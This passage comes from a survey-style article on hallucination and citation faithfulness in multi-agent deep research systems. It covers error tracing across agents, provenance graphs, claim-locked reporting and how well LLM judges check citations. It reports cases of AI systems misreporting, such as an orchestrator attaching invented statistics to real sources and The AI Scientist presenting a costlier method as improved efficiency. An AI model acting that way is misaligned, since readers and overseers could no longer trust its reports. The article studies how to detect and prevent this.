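Their method takes one sentence that an agent wrote and compares it with the material that agent received. It assumes that this material is correct and properly cited, so an agent that faithfully repeats someone else's mistake gets no blame for it. The test has four stages and stops at the first failure:

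1. **Hallucination.** A judge model copies out every input passage that supports the sentence. Software confirms that the passages are verbatim, and another model call checks whether together they fully support the sentence. If they don't, the agent hallucinated.
2. **Uncited input reliance.** The method removes passages that arrived without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on material that it couldn't trace to a source.
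3. **Uncited output.** The inputs had citations, but the sentence has none.
4. **Insufficient citations.** The sentence has citations, but they leave out a source that it needs.

Suppose the drafter of the library report receives two cited notes from different sources, one about the reopening and one about visits, and an uncited remark that the building has 12 study rooms. "The renovation required substantial investment" is a hallucination because none of the notes mention it. "The library has 12 study rooms" is uncited input reliance. The reopening date without its citation is uncited output, and a sentence that gives both the date and the visits but cites only the source for the date has insufficient citations.

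Of the four categories, only hallucination can be evidence-free elaboration as defined earlier, because in the other three the notes support the sentence. But hallucination is a broader category that also includes contradictions, smoothed conclusions, and sentences that are supported except for one detail.

Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in the final report by first testing the agent that wrote the final text. If that agent fails, they attribute the error to it and stop. If it passes, they follow the supporting passages back to whichever agent wrote them and repeat the test there, until they find an error or reach an original web page.

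To check the judge's labels, graduate students classified 50 AI-Q sentences by hand, two per sentence, with a third settling disagreements. The judge gave the same label 76% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is decent (kappa 0.62), but differences of a few points between categories could be noise. The check covered only AI-Q, so the labels for the other systems rest on the assumption that the judge works equally well on them.

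### Which agents make the mistakes

On 20 tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit runs all its agents on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. MS-Agent's figure is low partly because some of its final reports cite the internal identifiers of notes instead of web pages.

The next table shows how often each kind of text failed the test, counting all four error types.

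| Text tested | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summary of a single page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Answer combining several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Text that combines pages fails more often than text from a single page. In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts failed, compared with 70.8% of the researcher's notes. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the test for extracts is easier. An extract inherits a citation from its page, so it fails only if cutting it out of the page has changed or obscured its meaning.

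The share of mistakes that were hallucinations gives a better idea of how much text had no support. For AI-Q's researcher, that share was 79%, so roughly 56% of its sampled sentences went beyond the search results it had received. AI-Q's orchestrator, which drafts the report, made far fewer mistakes, and 31% of them were hallucinations, or about one sentence in ten. For MS-Agent's reporter, which drafts the chapters, nearly half of the sentences were hallucinations. These are the closest available estimates of how often a drafter goes beyond its notes, but they are probably too high for evidence-free elaboration alone because the hallucination label also includes other problems.

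An error in a note matters only if it reaches the report, so Hirsch and colleagues separately traced the errors that readers would see. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors started at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher, even though the researcher's own text was much worse.

Part of the explanation is that the orchestrator uses only some of what the researcher writes. But the tracing method is also biased toward attributing errors to the orchestrator. Suppose the researcher invents a visitor figure with a citation, and the orchestrator copies the figure but drops the citation. The trace finds the missing citation first, attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops, so the invented figure is never counted as a researcher error. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and a perfect orchestrator would not remove all of them.

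Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's final errors. The rest were citation faults, where the orchestrator had material for the sentence but the trail to a source was broken or incomplete. In MS-Agent, hallucinations were only about 11%. TrajectoryKit was the reverse, with 95%, and the researchers noticed a recurring pattern in which its orchestrator attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. (Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on overall quality.)

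### Two small fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q, separately, on 50 tasks.

The first change replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. Each note already ended with these extracts, so the change mainly removed the researcher's prose. The second change added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt, right after the existing "best-effort" instruction, telling it not to use information without citations.

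| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each fix raised recall by about 5 points without noticeably reducing quality. The averages have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be partly due to chance. However, all three versions ran on the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than it would seem from the standard errors alone.

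The instruction seems to have reduced mainly citation errors. Citation faults fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's remaining errors, so hallucinations made up a larger share. The researcher's share of final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Fixing the orchestrator's citations may have uncovered some of the researcher's mistakes, or the researcher's errors may have stayed the same while the total shrank.

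At 70% recall, three in ten statements that need a source still lack full support from their citations. Neither fix gives the orchestrator anything to write when the notes don't cover a point.

### What causes the unsupported text

These studies suggest that unsupported text comes from merging sources, weak models and thin retrieval. The evidence for merging is the strongest because some of it is experimental. When Hirsch and colleagues removed the merged notes, citations improved modestly. TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, so a difference between models can't explain why its error rate rose at each stage. The model made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarized one page, 50.0% when it wrote notes, and 92.5% when it assembled the report. But the later tasks involve more text and citations as well as more merging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

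The evidence that weak models cause hallucinations is mostly correlational. AI-Q and MS-Agent give their strongest models to the orchestrator, and in both systems the orchestrator's mistakes were much less likely to be hallucinations than the researcher's. TrajectoryKit's small model hallucinated at every stage. But the agents also do different jobs, and Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of the model from that of the job would require running the same system with the same model in every role. The clearest comparison is between single-page summaries by GPT-5 nano (0.9% mistakes) and gpt-oss-20b (14.9%), but TrajectoryKit's summarizer also accepts pages four times as long.

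In other results, better models didn't always fabricate less. In the citation check by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 76.8% of fact checks and its successor, Opus 4.6, only 54.2%. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat every OpenAI model. Zhan and colleagues found that the failure patterns they had identified persisted when they gave an agent a stronger model. A very weak model probably does make fabrication worse, though.

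Retrieving too little evidence is the most important cause of evidence-free elaboration, because it leaves the drafter with a heading to fill and little to put under it. The OPPO team found that fabrication tended to occur alongside poor information gathering. This is consistent with that explanation, but an obscure question could also cause both.

Zhan and colleagues came closer to an experiment by including unanswerable questions in their test. They took questions with known answers and changed a condition, such as a date, so that nothing could satisfy it. The right response was to report that there was no answer. Gemini did so for none of the 25 questions, OpenAI's system for 28%, and Salesforce's open-source system for 80%. But the Salesforce system got none of the answerable questions right, so it may simply report no answer too readily. Gemini, at least, answered even when no evidence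 could support an answer. These were short-answer questions, however, and a drafter may behave differently when it has to fill a whole section.

More searching may not fix this, since citations got worse as the cap on tool calls went up. Fifty more pages about libraries don't help with a sentence on renovation costs if none of them gives the cost. A system can also find the right page and not use it. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by content and found that, among the most relevant groups, agents left 84% of the small ones unused, against 74% of the large ones. A fact that only one or two pages mention is therefore more likely to drop out. Agents also used material from early searches far more than material from later ones. When an earlier agent drops evidence, the drafter is in the same position as if nobody had found it.

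None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to delete the evidence for one point from a section's notes and compare what the same drafter writes with and without it.

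## Recording where each claim came from

Even with complete logs, Hirsch and colleagues had to search for the passages behind each sentence, because the systems didn't fully record which passages supported it. A pipeline could keep a full record, called provenance, of which source, note and step each claim came from as it writes the report.

### Page logs, page links and passage links

Three records can pass for provenance. A page log lists the pages a run opened. A page link is an ordinary citation, which ties a sentence to a page. A passage link ties one claim to the words in a source that support it.

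Suppose the facts in the notes for the invented library report came from a news page on the town council's website, and a citation step later attached that page to the sentence "The renovation required substantial investment."

| Record | Entry for this sentence | What a checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Page log | The run opened the council page. | The search covered the renovation. |
| Page link | The sentence cites the council page. | Which page to read. |
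| Passage link | Blank | No collected text mentions the cost. |

The page log covers the whole run, so it would look the same whether or not the sentence had a source. The page link may even reassure readers, because the council page is about the renovation. The passage link exposes the problem, because it requires a quote about money and the page doesn't mention money.

*DeepWriter* (2025), a writing assistant that works from a fixed collection of documents, attributes text to individual paragraphs for a similar reason. The paper argues that citing an entire file makes a large document impractical to check. It also describes paragraph-level attribution as a guarantee that the text is reliable, which is too strong. A model required to cite a passage for every claim can cite "The library reopened after 14 months" for a claim about spending. That passage is real and on topic, but it doesn't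 establish what anyone spent. Someone still has to check whether each passage supports its claim.

A passage link that stops at a note shows only that the draft repeats the note correctly. If the council page read "The mayor expects about 58,000 visits" and the note read "The library had 58,000 visits", the link would make the claim look sound. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies what gets lost one step earlier, when an AI system turns a conversation into a stored memory. Five of its checks look for a denial that became an assertion or a missing "if", hedge, speaker or date. Two more cover arithmetic, such as a conclusion stored without the numbers behind it. When nothing in the source matches a stored sentence, FACTWASH marks the sentence as uncheckable instead of letting it pass.

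### What the PROV standard covers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for provenance called PROV in 2013. It describes provenance using entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as web pages, files and datasets. Activities are the processes that use or produce them, and agents are the people, organizations or programs responsible. In the library example, the council page, the note and the draft are entities, summarizing and drafting are activities, and the models and the company that runs them are agents.

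A developer with this record can find out which pages went into a draft and which model wrote a note. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents need more. A PROV record could show that the draft as a whole derives from the council note, even though the sentence about investment didn't come from the note. Developers could register every sentence as its own entity, but that wouldn't show whether a note supports a sentence, because a sentence that misreads a note still derives from it.

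Rasheed and colleagues' main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. One of its tasks was to make neural network training more energy-efficient without losing accuracy. The method it tested raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The system's paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency.

The logs contained the code and the measurements, but independent evaluators still spent hours working out what had gone wrong. If the efficiency claim had been linked to the result behind it, they would have found the contradictory numbers immediately.

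### A graph of claims and evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose that an agent build a graph of linked records for each request. A source node stores an excerpt, its address and a timestamp. A reasoning node stores an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. A claim node stores a statement and its position in the report. Each link records whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each "supports" link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence implies the claim.

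In the library graph, a path would run from the two visit counts, through a reasoning node for the division, to "Visits rose by about 41%." No path would lead to "Residents have widely welcomed it." If a local newspaper put the later count at 52,000 instead of 58,000, the graph could include a "contradicts" link to the 41% claim. Ordinary retrieval doesn't record such a conflict, because it ranks passages by how similar they are to a query, and both passages are about library visits.

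The graph lets us calculate four measures. The last column shows their values for the five-sentence library draft, assuming each cited sentence has one citation and the draft doesn't mention the newspaper's figure.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Library draft |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source implies the claim, divided by all citations | 2 of 3 (67%) |
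| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses, divided by all such conflicts | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim from its path and sources | needs timing |

The sentences on investment and on the residents' welcome have no path, so they lower coverage. The claim that the visits "prove" the redesign's success has a path but goes beyond its source, so it lowers soundness. If the drafter attached the council page to both evidence-free sentences, coverage would rise to 100% and soundness would fall to 2 of 5, or 40%. A high coverage score is therefore of little use without the soundness score.

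Contradiction transparency is harder to use, because somebody has to find all the conflicts, including those the system missed. A pipeline that retrieves only pages that agree also has no conflicts to disclose. To measure audit effort automatically, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path instead of timing people. By that count, a claim with no path would seem the easiest to check, even though the reader has to research it from scratch.

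In a constructed example of the measures, a system that hides its reasoning scores 33% on coverage, 25% on soundness and 0% on transparency, while one with an explicit graph scores 100% on all three. The example shows how the formulas work, but it isn't evidence that real systems improve when they build a graph.

The paper recommends checking claims during writing and blocking unverified ones from later steps. A check on the finished text can't recover reasoning that nobody recorded, and by then later sections may depend on an error.

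### Fixing the evidence before the prose

A stricter design decides what the report may claim before a model writes any of it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, call this claim-locked reporting. They built it for statistical reports on brain scans and clinical trials. It works like this:

1. **Evidence record.** The process starts from results that already exist, such as the output of ordinary statistical software.
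2. **Claim ledger.** A claim builder turns the results into a list of claims. Each entry has a pointer to its evidence, its numbers, the direction of any effect and the strongest language allowed. A claim without the evidence it needs never enters the ledger.
3. **Risk audit.** Fixed rules check each claim for known problems in the field, such as confusing two related variables.
4. **Policy.** A controller can lower the allowed strength of a claim or exclude it, but it can't raise the strength. It also writes instructions for the model, including phrases to avoid.
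5. **Rendering.** Ordinary software prints the numbers and tables directly from the ledger.
6. **Connecting prose.** The LLM writes short paragraphs around the locked content.

One report compared brain connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together, in obese and normal-weight people. In the first analysis, 10,041 connections differed between the groups. After adjustment for body mass index, only 8 did. A model free to choose which results to include might report only the 10,041.

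The claim builder puts both counts and the 99.9% drop into a single claim. The auditor then flags that BMI also defined the two groups, so the group label has little meaning apart from BMI. The controller therefore allows only cautious language and bans phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

Fan and colleagues ran each method several times on the same results and measured how many of the reported numbers stayed the same. The comparison method most similar to claim-locked reporting was a template in which software also prints the numbers but the LLM chooses which ones. The template reproduced only 61.1% of the numbers. Claim-locked reporting did better by 37.4 percentage points on brain scans and 20.5 on clinical trials.

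The evidence was the same in every run, so any change in the reported findings came from the writing. Reproducibility doesn't measure accuracy, though, because a system that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced a text also found a trend toward better preservation of the direction of effects.

Most research pipelines start from web pages rather than a table of finished statistics, so a model has to extract the facts first. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) proposes a writer for this case called ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the sources, maps them to an outline based on the user's request, and drafts each section from claims that keep their links to the sources. If the outline had a heading on the library's costs, the pipeline could detect before drafting that no facts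 belonged under it. *EviReport* (Liu, Li and colleagues) also organizes evidence into small traceable units before drafting.

Wu replaced only the report writer in three existing deep research systems, a bigger change than replacing notes with page extracts, as Hirsch and colleagues did. Wu reported that hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, while overall report quality stayed about the same. But the starting rate can't be worked out from these ratios, since a 4.5-fold reduction could be a fall from 45% to 10% or from 4.5% to 1%.

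Wu measured the change with an audit called ClaimProbe. It splits a report into claims and checks them against the retrieved evidence for hallucination, misattribution and citation quality. It also measures necessary-fact recall, which is whether the report includes the facts it needs. Citation recall doesn't measure this because it covers only the statements in the report.

ClaimWriter improved recall of necessary facts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. This matters because a writer could easily reduce hallucination by leaving things out. But the same paper introduced both ClaimWriter and the audit, ClaimProbe, and both treat a report as a set of claims tied to evidence, so a test with someone else's audit would make the result more convincing. ClaimProbe is also useful on its own, since it found missing evidence and misattributed claims in strong pipelines whose rubric scores remained stable.

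The links also help after publication. If the council corrected its visitor count, ClaimWriter could update the claims that depend on it, including the 41% increase, without redoing the rest of the report. Wu found that ClaimWriter carried such changes into revised reports more often than other update methods, and at a lower cost.

Designs like these need a rule for claims that fail. *ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a system that analyzes patient records. Every claim needs an "evidence certificate" that points to the result, the code that produced it, and the relevant parts of the study plan and data. The system accepts the claim only if these pointers lead to real files and the study's policy allows the wording. For a simple comparison of patient groups, the policy might allow "Patients on this drug had fewer hospital stays", but not "This drug prevents hospital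 stays."

ProCARE removes unsupported claims or rewrites them as limitations. In the library report, the sentence about substantial investment could become "The sources don't give the cost."

### Writing, auditing and repairing

Another option is to let the model draft first, then audit its claims and send back those that fail. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a version for people who write with AI. For each claim, the ledger records the evidence, a prediction of whether the evidence supports the claim, a confidence level and a short rationale. Supported claims stay in the draft. If the evidence is missing, mixed or contradictory, the author has to revise the claim, cut it or look for more evidence.

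An audit can also focus on the kinds of statement that models tend to add. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (2026) uses fixed rules and an LLM judge to audit risk reports on housing guarantees. The rules catch errors such as missing or inconsistent numbers. The audit also flags statements about causes, policy, markets, institutions or future outcomes that the supplied evidence doesn't imply.

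*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to XCIENTIST, a system that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes up the results. Before an experiment, a "validation contract" specifies the method, comparisons and output files required at each stage. Worker agents then write and run the code, and separate validators inspect the results before the next stage can start. A failed check leads to a repair or a narrower claim, and the failure stays on record.

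In one project, the plan was to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the first version replaced the model altogether. A report based on the plan would have credited the result to an addition that nobody had tested. In another project, the final system clearly improved on its predecessor, but some parts were not tested separately, so the evidence supported a claim about the whole system but not about every part.

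Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three similar systems on three research projects. They checked whether claims matched the cited sources, the code and the experiments. A claim is "drifted" if it has a confirmed mismatch and "unverifiable" if the available records are insufficient to decide. They then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims. The totals below sum their counts across the projects, and a claim can be counted more than once if it needed several kinds of support.

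| System | Claims checked | Drifted | Unverifiable | Unverifiable claims after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 39 supported, 8 drifted, 9 open |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 46 supported, 10 drifted, 9 open |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 28 supported, 16 drifted, 7 open |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 22 supported, 1 drifted, 3 open |

The initial audit confirmed mismatches in just under 1% of claims for both EvoScientist and XCIENTIST. After the wider search, the totals rose to 9 of 111 claims (8%) for EvoScientist and 4 of 362 (1%) for XCIENTIST. The initial audit had missed most of EvoScientist's known errors because the available records were too sparse to reveal them.

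However, the wider search supported 135 of the 198 unverifiable claims. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, found that 43% to 91% of the claims that the agents' own records didn't back proved correct on further checking. The benchmark also treats a claim as grounded even if it repeats a faulty tool output, so a claim with a good record can still be false. A missing record is a reason to check or flag a claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim is wrong.

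The comparison is limited because Wang and colleagues audited their own system and each system made different claims. They also didn't test the parts of XCIENTIST separately, so it's unclear whether the evidence records, the contracts or something else made the difference. When people reviewed 20 of the audit's labels, they kept 14 and changed six, five of them after recovering experiment records that the automated audit didn't have. Some "unverifiable" labels therefore reflect an incomplete search by the auditor.

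### Objections to provenance records

Even when the facts are locked, the prose connecting them can add unsourced claims. Suppose a model joins two sourced facts about the library: "It reopened in March 2024 after 14 months. As a result, yearly visits rose from 41,000 to 58,000." The words "as a result" add a causal claim that is in neither source. In the brain-scan example, the model similarly adds an interpretation of the numbers when it writes that the group label largely reflects differences in BMI.

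Claim-locked reporting deals with this by banning certain phrases and limiting strong language, but those rules only cover risks that someone anticipated. It is better to also audit the finished text, as ClaimProbe does, and to treat the connecting sentences as claims.

A record made after drafting can also be wrong about where a claim came from, because a model can find a matching passage for a sentence it wrote from memory. If the passage does support the claim, this matters little to readers, who mainly want to know that the evidence exists. It matters more to the developers, who will believe that the drafter worked from its notes and won't correct its habit of writing from memory.

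Making the record during drafting solves only part of this problem. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a model's inferences happen in internal computations that leave no readable trace. But if a model writes the reasoning nodes in their graph, those nodes are only the model's account of how it reached a conclusion, and that account may be wrong.

Records are more trustworthy when they include details that ordinary software can check, such as which passages the drafter received and whether a quotation is word for word. The evaluation of ProCARE similarly scores claims against the analysis files instead of accepting the system's own certificates.

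Requiring a passage for every claim still allows synthesis, because a claim can link to several passages and to the step that combines them. A good research report should include conclusions that appear in none of its sources, such as the 41% increase. In the claim ledger, the 99.9% drop rests on two separate counts. The instructions for the judge in *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported content through several AI steps, also allow it to combine sources. If one source lists some teams and another shows which of them John led, the judge may use both to count John's teams.

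Recording an inference doesn't make it valid, though. A drafter could link "The redesign succeeded" to the visitor counts and label the step "induction". A reviewer could find the weak step in the record, but would still have to reject it.

The last objection is that these records take a lot of work to create. XCIENTIST's evidence graph required three rounds of extraction on each of about 50,000 papers. Rasheed and colleagues reply that skipping the records only moves the work to readers, who have to reconstruct the evidence themselves. They add that better models won't remove the need, because readers of a correct report still have to know which source backs which claim. They also expect automated graph checks to take milliseconds per claim, but report no measurements of their own.

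When Fan, Li and colleagues compared methods for writing the brain-scan reports, claim-locked reporting used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process) and had the lowest median generation time, probably because the model had so little left to write. But token counts don't include the work of the experts who define the claims and risk rules for each new field.

For a short report based on two notes, reading the notes is probably quicker than building a graph. Records make more sense when many people will rely on a report or its sources are likely to change. A pipeline could save money by recording passages only for the main conclusions, but it would skip sentences like the one about substantial investment, as SmoothScore does.

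## Testing whether a source supports a claim

A passage link shows which words to read, but not whether they support the claim. A long report can contain hundreds of claims, so most systems use software to judge support. Their designs differ in detail but follow the same five steps.

1. **Split the draft into claims.** "The library reopened in March 2024 after 14 months" contains a date and a duration, and a source may support only one of them. The splitter also replaces pronouns, so that "Residents have widely welcomed it" becomes "Residents have widely welcomed the redesign".
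2. **Decide which claims need a source.** Transitions, recaps and common knowledge don't.
3. **Find candidate passages.** To test a citation, the checker opens the cited page. To find out whether a claim has any support at all, it has to search all the notes. Software usually cuts long documents into chunks and picks the few that best match the claim.
4. **Judge support.** A person or a model reads the claim next to the passages and decides whether it follows from them.
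5. **Add up the results**, usually as citation recall and citation precision.

Later steps can't repair a mistake in an earlier one. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, the claim splitter found about 91% of the claims that human evaluators had marked, so the other 9% were never judged. Two law-trained annotators tested the verdicts of *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers, but they worked from the tool's own list of claims, so they couldn't notice any that it had dropped. The search can also miss a passage that uses different words from the claim, so Hirsch and colleagues told their human annotators to search for paraphrases.

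The procedure began with human judges. Rashkin and colleagues defined when a statement is "attributable to identified sources" and showed that people can judge this reliably. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes how AutoAIS then replaced the human judge with a model, and how ALCE (2023) established the usual way to test citations today. FActScore, also from 2023, splits a long text into "atomic" facts and reports the share that a reference collection supports. It ignores citations, so a text can score well without citing anything.

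### Scoring the library draft

In the library draft, sentences (a), (b) and (e) have citations, and the notes support (a) and (b). Sentences (c), on substantial investment, and (d), on residents welcoming the redesign, have neither a citation nor support.

All five sentences need a source, so citation recall is 2/5 and citation precision is 2/3. Small changes to the rules or the citations give different scores for the same sentences.

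| Change | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/5 (40%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| The checker exempts (c) and (d) as common knowledge | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| The checker splits (a) into two claims | 3/6 (50%) | 3/4 (75%) |
| The drafter adds the council page as a citation for (c) and (d) | 2/5 (40%) | 2/5 (40%) |

Exempting (c) and (d) from needing a source raises recall by 27 points without any change to the draft. This mistake is easy to make because both sentences sound like common knowledge. A recall figure therefore means little without the rule for which sentences need a source.

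Many checkers skip that decision and look only at sentences with citations. Such a checker would give the library draft 2/3, even if the drafter added twenty more sentences like (c). This is a serious problem because evidence-free elaboration often has no citation. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a small research agent that runs on a laptop. Between 51% and 64% of the sentences in the agent's reports had no citation, and the score for whether sources supported its claims covered only the cited sentences.

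### Deciding which sentences need a source

DEER deals with this by giving every claim in a report one of six types, whether or not it has a citation.

| Type | Definition | What DEER does with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Checks it against the cited page |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | Checks it against that page |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Checks it against that page |
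| D | Repeats or introduces other parts of the report | Doesn't check it |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | Doesn't check it |
| F | Needs a source, but the report gives none | Doesn't check it |

Types B and C exist because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. A model finds the earlier sentence a claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. In the reports Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims in types A to C had their own citation. Inheriting citations extended the check to about 91% of them. If the model picks the wrong earlier sentence, the claim should still fail when the judge reads the cited page.

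Type F is the closest to evidence-free elaboration. *DEER* gives the example "These panels can last for 50 years without degradation." The type also includes claims whose citation the drafter dropped, because DEER uses only the finished report, not the notes.

Finding these claims improves on checking only cited sentences, but DEER's scoring method uses them poorly. Its Evidence Coverage score is the share of all claims that fall in types A to C, which is 3/5 for the library draft. Recaps and common knowledge lower this score as much as unsourced assertions do. Another score, Information Amount, counts the supported claims in types A to C plus all claims in types D and E. The library draft gets 2 points if the classifier labels (c) and (d) as type F, but 4 if it labels them as type E. Reporting the share of type F claims separately would be more useful.

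The classifier is also likely to confuse types E and F. GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 68% when it labeled all six types (100% is perfect). The score rose to 79% when Han and colleagues tested only whether it could separate types A to C from types D to F, but that test puts E and F in the same group, so it doesn't show whether the classifier can tell them apart.

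The classifier's instructions may add to the confusion. They list numbers and specific results as signs that a claim needs a source, and they put general knowledge and subjective claims in type E. Sentence (c) has no number, and (d) could pass for an opinion. Since most evidence-free elaboration is general, a filter that relies on specificity will tend to miss it.

*CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, has a separate "not cited" verdict. Its judge gives one verdict on the original citation and another on whether all the evidence supports the claim. If someone later found a council report with the renovation's cost, (c) could count as supported by the evidence, but its citation verdict would still be "not cited".

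### How accurate the judges are

Either a small verifier or a large LLM judge can do the fourth step, judging whether the source supports the claim. Many small verifiers use natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text implies another. MiniCheck and HHEM are small models made to check claims against documents, and they cost far less to run than a large general-purpose model prompted to do the same task.

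The standard test for programs that check whether a source supports a claim is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. It scores each checker by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that gives the same answer every time gets 50%.

*HalluGuard* (2025) lists the largest MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, at 77.4%. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports 79.5% for its own checker in November 2026, about level with the best published results. That checker's scores range from 60% on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, to 91% on REVEAL. MiniCheck also scores low on ExpertQA, at 59%, so either that set is very hard or its labels are unreliable.

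AttributionBench (2024) reports an older, often-quoted figure of about 80% F1 for a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task. Comparing it with newer figures doesn't show whether checkers have improved, because the measures and claims differ.

A checker can also do worse on unfamiliar material. In *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck's plain accuracy was 69% on one set of financial claims and 59% on another. Extra training on financial examples raised these figures to 76% and 63%.

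Accuracy can be misleading when most of the claims tested have support. Han and colleagues tested DEER's judge on 87 claims, of which the cited pages supported 82. The judge got 77% right, but accepting every claim without reading anything would have scored 94%. The researchers recognized this imbalance and made a harder set by negating claims or changing their numbers. The judge got 88.5% of that set right. This shows that it can detect contradictions, but not whether it can tell when a page never mentions a claimed detail, such as the cost of a renovation.

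Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight LLM judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, using one long report covering 25 topics. The researchers altered about 60% of the report's claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect, and a person reviewed every ground-truth label. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook page that was on topic but described an infinite sum.

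The judges' F1 scores for deciding whether the page supported the claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and no judge was clearly best. They rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest alterations but also 18% to 47% of the good citations. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is excessive strictness.

That conclusion doesn't fit every judge. The published rates imply that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 citations and wrongly accepted about 12, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected about 21 and wrongly accepted about 71. Some of those 71 may have been unaltered claims. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, yet the cited pages supported only 18% of the claim-citation pairs, so a fair number of unaltered claims must have cited pages that didn't support them. These unsupported but unaltered claims resemble evidence-free elaboration more than the altered claims do, and the 86% figure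 doesn't cover them.

### How often judges disagree with people and each other

Researchers usually check these judges against human reviewers. Three 2026 papers compare automated labels with human ones: *Peerify* for claims in peer reviews, *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* for search answers, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* for research reports. The next table adds GANDR's legal answers.

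| Source | Verdicts available | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | supported or unsupported | 80–95% |
| *Peerify* | full, partial or no support | 90% |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | fully supported or not | 69% |
| *GANDR* | four verdicts | 46% |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of verdicts. In *Peerify*, agreement rises to 97% if a one-step difference, such as full instead of partial support, counts as a match. *GANDR* reports that its tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked enough support but chose different labels. *GANDR*'s two annotators agreed with each other 88.5% of the time, so people can do the task fairly consistently.

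In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 85% of the disagreements between the LLM and the researcher were cases where only the LLM accepted a claim as fully supported. Most of the judges that Leung and colleagues tested were too strict instead. There may be no general correction for LLM judges, so a team that relies on one should compare its judgments with people's on the team's own reports.

Different verifiers can also produce very different error rates from the same text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measured unsupported citations at about 3% with a lenient verifier and 14% to 18% with a strict one. On 300 cited sentences, three verifiers mostly agreed about which citations had support. But when one verifier flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. An editor who reads only the flagged sentences would therefore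 read a largely different set depending on the verifier.

### Vague claims and partial support

Vague claims are hard to judge because many passages seem to fit them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, agreement on full support rose from 69% to 75% after the researchers excluded one system whose claims were often unclear.

A lenient judge might accept that a note saying a renovation took 14 months supports the claim "The renovation required substantial investment", since long projects tend to be expensive. One way to test this is to give the judge the same note with the opposite claim, "The renovation was cheap". The note doesn't rule that out either, so it doesn't establish the cost.

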